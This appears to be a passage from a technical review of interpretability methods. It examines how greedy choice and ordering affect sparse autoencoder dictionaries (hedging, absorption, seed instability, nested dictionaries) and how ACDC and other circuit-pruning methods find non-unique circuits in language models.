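The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations of 768 numbers from 16,384 known features, most of them arranged in trees. They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 atoms and code lengths from 15 to 45, using five seeds per setting. The MP-SAEs again explained the most variance, but their atoms matched the true features poorly, both in direction and in when they were active. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best. The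 pattern was the same with a deeper hierarchy of up to six levels, where the argument for choosing atoms one at a time should have been strongest.

They traced part of the problem by putting the same features into fewer dimensions, which makes the features overlap more. The other SAE types then explained less of the variance, while the MP-SAEs explained more even as their atoms moved further from the true features. At every step the loop searches the whole dictionary for an atom that fits the residual, and when features overlap a lot, some atom will fit by accident. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) reports a similar impression from work on other encoders, that about two steps may help but too many seem to make overfitting easy.

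A dictionary with a quarter as many atoms as there are features must mix some of the features, but all the types had 4,096 atoms, so this can't explain the gap between them. The order effect may not explain the whole gap either, because an MP-SAE also uses its dictionary as its encoder and the other types do not. A TopK SAE with the same restriction would be a closer comparison. The three publications with critical results have overlapping authors, so their results are not fully independent.

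### What a coarse first atom does to the finer ones

Costa and colleagues applied an MP-SAE with 1,000 atoms to handwritten digits, using ten steps per image. The atoms with the largest average weights looked like whole digits. The MP-SAE usually chose these early and added individual pen strokes later. For a zero with a stray stroke inside it, the first two atoms showed both the zero and the stroke. A standard SAE that had also learned whole digits never recovered the stroke.

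This example supports the case for a coarse first atom. The stroke was not part of an ordinary zero, so subtracting the zero left the stroke visible. The composite c, by contrast, already contains a and b. The table shows the codes from plain matching pursuit when the two-coordinate signal has one unit of a and a varying amount of b.

| True amount of b | First atom | Weight of c | Weight of a | Weight of b |
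|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | a | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | a | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | c | 1.06 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | c | 1.27 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | c | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

Up to 0.41, b's weight equals the true amount. Beyond that, c enters first, and b's weight drops below zero, then rises back to zero as the true amount reaches 1. A reader who looked only at b's weight would conclude that b was present in the first two signals and absent from the others, which contain more of it. A probe limited to one atom would make the same mistake. This may be one reason MP-SAEs do badly on sparse probing, though nobody has shown that their dictionaries contain many composites of this kind.

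The usefulness of a coarse atom therefore depends on how it relates to the finer ones. If it represents something separate, as "animal" does when its direction is orthogonal to "dog", the finer weights keep their ordinary meaning. If it is a mixture of the finer atoms, their weights become corrections to it. The −0.1 for b means "slightly less b than c implies", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that c was chosen first, and the final code sums the steps without recording their order.

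## Which features a dictionary learns

Matching pursuit chooses atoms from an already trained dictionary. In an ordinary SAE, gradient descent trains the dictionary by adjusting all the atoms together, from random starting values, to reduce a single loss, so the training is not greedy. The loss measures reconstruction error, and a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active atoms low.

Order can still affect what the dictionary learns, either through the random initialization, which may favor some features over others, or through training in stages. Two better-known faults, feature hedging and feature absorption, also distort correlated features, but they come from the dictionary's size and the loss. In this section, a feature is a direction that the model or a simulation uses, and an atom is a direction that the SAE learned.

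### Too few atoms for correlated features

Hedging occurs when a dictionary has fewer atoms than there are features and the features are correlated. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) began with an SAE that had a single atom. Their artificial activations contained two features of length 1 at right angles. One, the parent, was present in 25% of the activations. The other, the child, was present in a fifth of those and never without the parent, just as "dog" never occurs without "animal".

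Given only one atom, the SAE learned a mixture of the two features, with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. Ideally, it would have learned only the parent. When the two features occurred independently, the atom matched one of them exactly.

To find the reason, the researchers calculated the loss for every possible mixture, in a case where the parent occurs alone in 30% of activations and with the child in 10%. If the atom is cos θ · parent + sin θ · child, the expected squared error is

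0.30 · sin²θ + 0.10 · (1 − sin 2θ)

A pure parent atom (θ = 0) reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child completely, so its loss is 0.100. The lowest loss, 0.070, comes at about 17 degrees, where the atom contains 0.30 units of the child for each unit of the parent. Squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones, so this slightly mixed atom has a lower loss than the pure one. A sparsity penalty makes almost no difference, because the child never appears without the parent and mixing it in doesn't make the atom active more often.

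This resembles crowding out in regression, where the selected variable is also credited with part of the omitted variable's contribution. But an SAE with a single atom makes no earlier choice that could have excluded the child.

The control experiment compared one atom with two, using features that were correlated but not parent and child. The second feature was present in 20% of activations with the first and in 10% of those without it. With a weak sparsity penalty, a single atom mixed the two features. Swapping the percentages made the correlation negative, and the atom then included a negative amount of the second feature. With two atoms and the same data and penalty, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in both cases. Only the capacity had changed, so hedging is an effect of capacity. The control doesn't extend to a parent and child, because a second atom then replaces hedging with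 absorption.

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging by adding atoms to trained SAEs. They added 64, continued training, and trained an unextended copy on the same data for comparison. They measured how much further the old atoms had moved along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. In Gemma-2-2b, this extra movement was large for dictionaries of up to about 4,096 atoms and much smaller for wider ones, but still above zero at 65,536.

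In one case, a single atom added to an existing dictionary came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The existing atom that lost the most to it represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Joint training therefore lets an old atom shed what it had absorbed from another feature once a better atom for that feature is available. Freezing the old atom would have kept "rel" and stylesheets mixed together.

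### When the loss rewards leaving a feature out

Absorption can occur even when every feature has an atom available. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified it in SAEs that seemed to have an atom for each first letter of a word. For example, the word "short" always has two features, "starts with S" and "short". An SAE can represent both exactly with two separate atoms, each with a weight of 1, or with a single atom that points in their combined direction, with a weight of 1.41, while the "starts with S" atom stays off. A sparsity penalty favors the single atom because fewer atoms are active and the total weight is 1.41 instead of 2.

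They confirmed this with four artificial features and four atoms. One feature was present in 25% of activations and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rare features occur only with the common one, still in 5% of activations. The rare feature's atom now pointed towards both features, and the common feature's atom switched off whenever the rare one was present.

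Limited capacity can't be the cause of absorption, since the dictionary had an atom for every feature. The order of discovery isn't needed to explain it either, because Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so a perfect optimizer with no starting bias would favor it too.

In a 16,000-atom SAE for Gemma-2-2B, an atom for words starting with S was inactive on the word "short", and an atom for "short" was active instead. The "short" atom's direction overlapped slightly with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the first atom's did. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on how the model named the first letter. That effect disappeared once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from the atom.

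Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Adding atoms to reduce hedging therefore tends to increase absorption.

Later work has mostly looked for the cause in the loss and the data. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to enforcing sparsity on each activation separately, which does not keep the choice of atoms consistent across activations. It adds a term to the loss to encourage that consistency. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) randomly replaces words in the training text with a filler, which separates features that usually occur together. This reduced absorption in two language models, as one would expect if co-occurrence were the cause.

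*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links absorption to partial minima, points where training can stall although a better solution may exist elsewhere. In its example, one atom responds only to Border Collies and another to the three remaining dog breeds. The hierarchy of dogs and breeds makes absorption possible, but if training can stall at several such points, the random initialization may influence which breed gets its own atom.

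Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the reverse case, in which one atom for a whole family, such as fruit, replaces the atoms for its members. Suppose that k members are active, that each differs from the shared direction by a part of length α, and that every active atom costs λ. Separate atoms reconstruct the activation exactly and cost λk. The family atom costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is at least as cheap when

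λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and 0.375 for three. In simulations, trained SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings, so the formula accounts for much of the behavior even without a term for order of discovery.

### The same data from a different start

The 30% figure given earlier for shared features in Llama 3 8B depends on a strict matching rule. Atoms have no natural numbering, so Paulo and Belrose paired each atom in one SAE with exactly one in the other. They chose the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. They computed one pairing from the atoms and another from the corresponding encoder directions. An atom counts as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

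By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 atoms, trained on a middle layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their atoms. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's atoms had no counterpart in any of the other eight. All nine SAEs saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting values differed. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active atoms, and rose with longer training.

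An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its SAEs were robust to the seed, but it compared only two seeds. The seeds changed both the data samples and the starting values, which made the test harder in one way. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier work on stability used smaller dictionaries and a different type of SAE, both of which affect stability.

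Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 atoms each on a middle layer of GPT-2, again with the data order fixed. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if any atom there had a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is consistent with the lower figures, because the rule ignores the encoder, and the model and the dictionary also differ. Requiring one-to-one pairs hardly changed which atoms matched.

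The type of SAE made a large difference. The table compares four types with about the same number of active atoms.

| SAE type | Variance explained | Atoms that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Atoms that reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a penalty on the sum of weights | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK, with 64 active atoms | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several code lengths at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
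| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each atom | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

TopK reconstructs best but depends most on initialization. More training helps only up to a point, with the share of TopK atoms that almost never reappear leveling off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Individual unstable atoms seldom reappear, but the set from one run lies in nearly the same subspace as the set from another, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in almost every run, while the atoms for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

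The same ambiguity arose with atoms a, b and c in the previous section, where any two could reproduce the signal. The random start breaks the tie, much as column order does in regression. Chance therefore affects which atoms appear, but not necessarily which part of the activation they cover. The simulation shows that this mechanism alone can make atoms unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable atom in a real model.

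Agreement between two runs can also be misleading. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, which build their atoms from averages of training examples, to runs that shared the same starting values. If shared starting values can produce agreement by themselves, a test of seed dependence has to change them for every part of the SAE.

### Dictionaries trained on what earlier ones missed

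Boosting makes dictionary training sequential. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on a model's activations, subtract its reconstruction, train a second SAE on the residual, and so on up to eight SAEs. The final explanation is the sum of their reconstructions. Earlier SAEs stay fixed when later ones are added. The procedure has the same form as forward selection, except that each step adds a whole dictionary.

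The parent and child from the hedging experiment show how order can matter. Suppose each stage has one atom with nonnegative weights, and ignore biases and sparsity penalties. The parent again occurs alone in 30% of activations and with the child in 10%.

| Atom in the first stage | Atom in the second stage | Loss after one stage | Loss after two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best mixture: 0.96 parent + 0.29 child | 0.96 child − 0.29 parent | 0.070 | 0.025 |
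| The parent, forced in | The child | 0.100 | 0 |

The mixture is the better choice for the first stage, but its residual points in opposite directions depending on whether the child is present. A single atom with non-negative weights can correct the residual in only one of those directions. Forcing the parent in first makes the first stage worse, but the final result is then perfect.

Both rows use two atoms, so the difference between them is an order effect, but both causes contribute to it. The first stage produces the mixture because it lacks room, and the freeze keeps the mixture there after the second atom adds room. Real stages have thousands of atoms, so they should hedge much less than this, and the example doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

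Gadgil and colleagues report that the first SAE learns broad features and the last learns specific ones. In Pythia 160M, for example, one atom from the first SAE covers words associated with programming, while one from the last covers terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". The published evidence is thin because it consists of one pair of atoms per model, with descriptions written by a language model. In another model, the example from the first SAE is the word "where", which is not a broad concept.

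The results for fit and stability are firmer. On Gemma 2-2B, eight boosted SAEs explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for a single SAE with the same total number of atoms. Gadgil and colleagues measured stability by finding each atom's closest match anywhere in four other runs and averaging the similarities. The average of eight independently trained SAEs scored 0.633, boosting scored 0.583, and the single large SAE scored 0.268. The ranking was the same in the other two models. Atoms trained in stages were somewhat less reproducible than atoms trained independently, but much more reproducible than those in one large dictionary.

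These scores compare complete sequences, so they don't measure how much the first SAE determines what the later ones learn. The stages can't simply be reordered, because each later SAE learns from the residual left by the earlier ones. A direct test would replace the first SAE with one from another seed, then retrain the later ones on the same data and from the same starting values. Gadgil and colleagues don't report such a test.

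### Nested dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) puts the order into the loss instead of the training schedule. The first few atoms must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the errors from all these reconstructions. Every atom trains throughout, but the first atoms have to contribute to every reconstruction, while the last contribute only to the full dictionary's.

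The early atoms therefore tend to learn general features, and the design discourages absorption. If an early atom for "starts with S" switched off at the word "short", the smallest group would reconstruct that word badly, because it cannot use the "short" atom. In an artificial hierarchy of features, a standard SAE switched parent atoms off when their children were present, while the Matryoshka SAE kept them on and recovered the features almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard SAEs but slightly worse reconstruction.

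The hedging study found that the smallest group mixes child features into its parent atoms because it is in effect a very narrow SAE. The reconstruction error doesn't reveal this mixing. Chanin and colleagues gave the early level an adjustable weight, β, in the loss. At β = 0, the SAE is ordinary, with all its atoms trained jointly for the full reconstruction. At the other extreme, the early atoms are trained only for their own level, as in the first stage of a greedy procedure.

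They tested this on one parent feature with three equally common children. Joint training produced absorption, and the greedy extreme produced hedging. At β = 0.25 the two errors roughly cancelled, and the SAE recovered all four features almost perfectly. When the children had different frequencies, no single β suited all of them. In Gemma-2-2b, they used five levels and ten seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs that gave each level about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one outperformed both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several measures but not all.

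This is the closest thing to a controlled test of order in dictionary training, because it varies the priority of the early atoms while keeping the data and the number of atoms fixed. It shows that the priority changes what those atoms represent, and that keeping some priority works better than removing it entirely.

Ordered SAEs go further and give every atom its own place in the sequence. Wang, Quach and colleagues (*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025) also froze the atoms one by one during training, starting with the first, in a simulation with 100 features. The average similarity between learned atoms and true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. The ordered version also had the lowest reconstruction error, which surprised the researchers because its rules are stricter. This may mean that the settings suited it better. In a second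 simulation with tighter controls, it recovered the features about as well as the other types.

On Gemma-2-2B, without freezing, ordered SAEs from different seeds had their atoms in largely the same order, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.8. Their early atoms were more reproducible than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but their later atoms were less so, and average reproducibility over the whole dictionary was lower. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in every run.

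High agreement can also mean that the later atoms have barely trained. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on different text collections but from the same random starting values. The sequences agreed almost perfectly, and the researchers suspect this is because the later atoms had hardly moved from those values.

To test for an order effect in a nested dictionary, an experimenter would have to change which features the early atoms learn, for example by copying the first group of atoms from another run, freezing it, and retraining the rest. Renumbering the atoms before training would not test for the effect, because they are all random at that point and the numbers are only labels. No published study seems to have changed the early features in this way, though Wang and colleagues warn that a wrong imposed order can suppress other, equally valid sets of atoms.

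## Pruning a network to a circuit

The effect of order is easier to test in circuit pruning than in dictionary training, because the software has a setting that lets a researcher change the testing sequence while keeping the model, prompts and threshold the same.

A language model such as GPT-2 consists of layers of attention heads and MLPs, which are blocks of ordinary neurons. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. Any component can therefore influence any later one, and each such pair counts as a connection.

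### How ACDC chooses what to delete

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the model's output:

1. Take a connection into the component nearest the output.
2. Ablate it, which means replacing the value it carries. The replacement is usually the value from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information the task needs.
3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the full model.
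4. If the change is below a threshold, delete the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Go on to the next connection, working back towards the input.

Let D(C) be the KL divergence between the full model's next-word probabilities and those of the circuit C. This measure is zero when the two agree exactly. ACDC deletes connection e when

D(C without e) − D(C) < τ

The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but not the total increase, so small increases can add up. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, applied ACDC to Pythia-1.4B, a model with 80,581 connections, using a threshold of about 0.0006. The circuit kept 2.6% of the connections, and its final divergence was 0.50, almost 800 times the threshold. The paper's printed formula omits the second term, D(C), which would make the threshold apply to the total divergence,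 but a circuit could hardly finish that far above the threshold under such a rule.

ACDC makes a single pass and never restores a deleted connection. A deletion near the output can also lead to many later ones. Once a head has lost all its connections towards the output, the connections into it can no longer affect the result, so ACDC deletes them too.

### Why the last candidate tested survives

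Suppose that connections A and B can replace each other and that the divergence threshold is 0.004. Suppose also that removing only A gives a divergence of 0.001, removing only B gives 0.003, and removing both gives 0.500.

| Tested first | Cost of deleting it | Cost of then deleting the other | Connection that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.499 | B |
| B | 0.003 | 0.497 | A |

When ACDC could remove either of two connections but not both, it keeps the one it tests last, whereas forward selection keeps the one it accepts first. ACDC compares each connection only with a threshold, so it can delete the more useful of the two just because it tested that one first. Backward elimination in regression would remove the less useful one whatever the column order, because it compares all the candidates and removes the one whose loss worsens the fit least.

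The surviving component, B, then looks more important than it is in the full model. The performance loss from deleting B is 0.003 while A is present and 0.499 after A is removed, so an analyst who tests B inside the finished circuit will find it indispensable.

Partial substitutes can also produce this effect. If deleting a connection raises ACDC's metric by 0.003 at the start but by 0.005 once a partial substitute is gone, and the deletion threshold is between these values, the connection survives only if ACDC tests it after removing the substitute. By default, ACDC tests lower-numbered heads first, so among substitutes in one layer the highest-numbered head tends to survive. It also works from later layers to earlier ones, which favors components nearer the input.

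Like backward elimination, ACDC keeps two connections that are useful only together, because both are present at the start.

Backup components are a harder case. As Chen and colleagues recount, earlier researchers found heads in GPT-2 that stay largely inactive until someone ablates the heads that normally supply the answer. Others described a "hydra effect", in which ablating an important head or layer causes another to compensate. If ablating a main head activates its backup, the output barely changes, so pruning can delete the main head and keep the backup.

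ACDC may partly avoid this problem because it cuts single connections rather than whole heads. When it cuts only a head's direct connection to the output, a backup in a later layer still receives that head's signal and may stay inactive.

### Shuffling the attention heads

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of ACDC's order, using GPT-2 and the two-name task described at the start. They shuffled the heads within each layer but still went from the last layer to the first, and they kept the threshold at 0.00398. Only the order of the heads was random.

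The circuits averaged 353 connections. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. About half of a typical circuit therefore depended on how the heads happened to be numbered. On prompts that the full model always gets right, the circuits chose the right name 90.75% of the time on average.

The effect was larger when the researchers replaced ablated values with zero instead of values from a corrupted prompt. The circuits then averaged 2,195 connections and 87.5% accuracy. They all shared only 302 out of 6,951 connections, about a seventh of a typical circuit.

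*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example that helps explain why zero ablation produces larger circuits. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activity hardly varied between questions. A circuit tested with zeros has to keep the connections that carry such constant signals, so there may be more connections whose inclusion depends on the testing order.

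Chen and colleagues do not state how many orders they tried, but their totals imply a minimum. With zero ablation, the average circuit has 1,893 connections beyond the 302 common to all, so at least four circuits are needed to cover the other 6,649. The same calculation gives at least three for the smaller circuits. The number of orders matters because each extra run can only shrink the common set and enlarge the total.

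This is the clearest evidence of an order effect in circuit pruning, though it covers one model and one task. It may understate the effect because the researchers never changed the order of the layers.

### Searches with no testing order

The same study also used Edge Pruning, which adjusts all the connections together by gradient descent. It has no testing order, but its result depends on a random seed. When it was set to match all of the full model's next-word probabilities, as ACDC does, its circuits on the same task averaged 499 connections. They shared 226 out of 787, or 29%, the same percentage as for ACDC with corrupted prompts.

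The match is only rough, because the number of seeds isn't stated either, but it suggests that reordering the heads in a greedy search changes the circuit about as much as changing the starting point of a joint search. When Chen and colleagues replaced the score with one based only on the task's answer, the Edge Pruning circuits shared only 35 of 644 connections. The choice of score made more difference here than the choice between greedy and joint search.

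A third method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It has no testing order or random seed, but its circuits for the same task still differed when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts.

Ranking connections independently instead of testing them in sequence can also make the circuit worse. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with a refined version of attribution patching at equal circuit sizes. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while those from attribution patching recovered 2–15%. The researchers note that independent ranking can produce a disconnected set of connections. ACDC's result depends on the order of its tests, but each test takes account of the connections already removed.

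### A penalty on reusing connections

To look for alternatives deliberately, Chen and colleagues used another joint method, DiscoGP. It gives each connection e an adjustable score l_e, and a function σ turns that score into a probability of keeping the connection. Training rewards circuits that perform the task, have few connections and leave the rest of the network unable to perform it. After finding a first circuit R, they added a penalty to the loss:

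λ · (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the connections in R

Here |E| is the number of connections in the whole network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the expected number of connections from R that the new circuit will reuse. The new circuit can still reuse connections if they improve it enough to outweigh the penalty.

This produced the pair of perfect circuits mentioned at the start, which overlap by 4.1%. Without the penalty, two seeds also produced perfect circuits, but these overlapped by 18.5%. Rerunning a search from new seeds can therefore make a mechanism look closer to unique than it is.

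The 4.1% overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The two circuits share 96 connections, while two random selections of the same sizes would share around 46. Of the components that appear in either circuit, 64.2% appear in both, so the circuits differ more in their connections than in their components.

The two circuits also aren't independent mechanisms that can each take over if the other fails. When the researchers removed one circuit and left the rest of the network running, including almost all of the other circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names. The 96 shared connections may be essential to both circuits, or the thousands of connections outside both may interfere once one circuit is gone. Training rewarded this outcome, so it doesn't show how circuits found in other ways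 would behave.

The researchers repeated the search until they had 20 circuits, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together the circuits used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in all of them. With those 11 alone, the network gave the right name more than 90% of the time.

### Three connections on one path

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 connections for the smallest set that still worked. They found three, which form a single path from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. With every other connection set to zero, this path chose the right name in 86.7% of cases.

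Removing any one of the same three connections from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and removing all three lowered it only slightly further, to 31.2%.

The model needs at least two of the three connections. They are therefore not simple substitutes, since one would then be enough, or links in a chain, since all three would then be needed. No two of them connect the input to the output, so other connections must complete the route, and the study doesn't explain how. The damaged model also does more than lose information, because its accuracy of 31% is well below chance and it ranks the wrong name higher in over two-thirds of cases.

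A pruning method that scored accuracy and started from the full model would delete whichever of the three connections it tested first, since that would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. It would then have to keep the other two, because deleting either would lower accuracy by about 68 points, but those two would no longer form a path. ACDC's result could differ, because it scores divergence and may already have deleted much of the network before it reaches these connections. The example shows that pruning can depend on order even when the candidates are not interchangeable.

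Whether the three connections are replaceable also depends on which prompts count as a single task. Removing them from the circuits found with the penalty reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the start, the search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They then split the prompts by whether the person named twice came first or second in the opening clause. For each half, the search found a sparse, accurate circuit that used none of the three.

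### Rival explanations without a greedy search

An exhaustive search can show whether alternative circuits exist, because its result doesn't depend on the order in which candidates are checked. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

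They found that an explanation could fail to be unique in four ways:

- Many different subnetworks computed XOR without error.
- A single subnetwork had several valid interpretations as a set of logic gates.
- Two different algorithms both matched the network's internal states perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on those states.
- Each algorithm matched in more than one place in the network.

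Order can't have caused any of this. Each explanation met the field's usual standards perfectly, so a better search would not have singled one out. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses.

Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that large models have rival circuits too. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with network size. If there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same output.

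The argument assumes that the circuits match the full model, which the counting doesn't prove. The number of circuits is also too small for the argument to work on realistic datasets. In the proof's simplified network, GPT-2 would have 156 removable parts and so at most 2^156 circuits. The bound on the number of distinguishable outputs at least doubles with every prompt, so with 156 prompts it exceeds the number of circuits. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the proof.

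### Do different circuits do different things?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different while carrying out the same computation. In their copying task, the prompt contains, in order, five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model must predict the target. They drew the words from four bands by how common they were in the model's training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with three sets of prompts per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

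The table shows the connections two circuits share as a percentage of all connections in either one. It also shows how accurate circuits found on rarer words were on more common words, and vice versa.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rarer-word circuits on commoner words | Commoner-word circuits on rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 43.1% | 29.3% |
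| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In the largest model, two runs on different prompts from the same word-frequency band overlapped by only 38.5%. Using prompts from different bands lowered the overlap by another two percentage points, so most of the variation was unrelated to how common the words were.

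Transfer between bands was good but not perfect, with a low of 71.7% in the largest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are generally larger and contain much of what the other circuits use. The smallest model was poor at the task even before pruning, so its figures are weaker evidence about the circuits.

In a more direct test, the researchers took the connections that ACDC had chosen for only one of the five conditions, added them to the connections common to all five, and measured the gain in accuracy. These extra connections helped in the other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own, which suggests that they weren't specialized for it. ACDC chose only 1–2% of them in all three runs for their condition, so most were probably accidents of the search. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions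 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

The method can detect a real difference between circuits. The researchers trained small models to copy a word under one cue and recall a memorized answer under another, and confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules used different components. The method then found that the circuits differed in structure and function.

Bayat Makou and colleagues think that greedy pruning has to choose among replaceable connections, and that small changes in wording affect which ones it chooses. This fits the result of shuffling the heads, but their runs changed the prompts and not the testing order, so they can't separate an order effect from the other effects of a new sample.

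Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a different conclusion about GPT-2 and the two-name task. To examine whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would report the same mechanism, Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published work, including the type of ablation, the score and the threshold. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the selection rule.

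The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits had the mechanism mainly in the early layers, and 44% had it in the late layers. These methods use gradients to score all the connections at once, so the disagreement doesn't come from testing them in a particular order.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits gave correct answers on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed in 60% of cases, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, and presents this as a response to the idea that they are different descriptions of one mechanism.

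That conclusion is too strong for circuits that perform the task well. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes, where guessing would produce low agreement. At the other end of the range, accuracy reached 95% and raw agreement 92%. Kappa stayed low there because the circuits failed on different prompts, even though they gave the same result on most prompts. By contrast, the circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models.

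The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Accurate circuits found with the same settings seem to behave similarly, while different settings can produce circuits that barely do the task. Neither study shows what happens when only the order changes. Chen and colleagues did change only the order, but they report the average accuracy of the resulting circuits, not whether those circuits fail on the same prompts. It is still unclear whether the circuits ACDC finds under different orders behave the same way.

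### When alternatives are easy to find

Whether an explanation has alternatives can also depend on how demanding the test is. Yavuz gave three small models riddles such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The answer is Scar, and the main character is Simba. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had when the model was asked the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model favor "Simba" or its equivalent in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons.

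In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led the other by less than 4 on the model's internal scoring scale, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

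This pattern can arise without a separate backup mechanism. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so a group with a much larger effect than necessary could often be split into two parts that were each sufficient. This is easier when the lead is small. The number of alternatives therefore partly reflects the distance to the threshold, and a neuron that looks replaceable when the model is unsure may be necessary when the model is confident.

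### Different prompts, different mechanisms

Two circuits for the same task can also differ because the model handles some prompts differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by comparing 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive versions of the same sentence, across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one did, and in seven, neither did.

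Here each circuit may be right for its own prompts, and neither could replace the other. This differs from redundancy, where several circuits can handle the same prompt.

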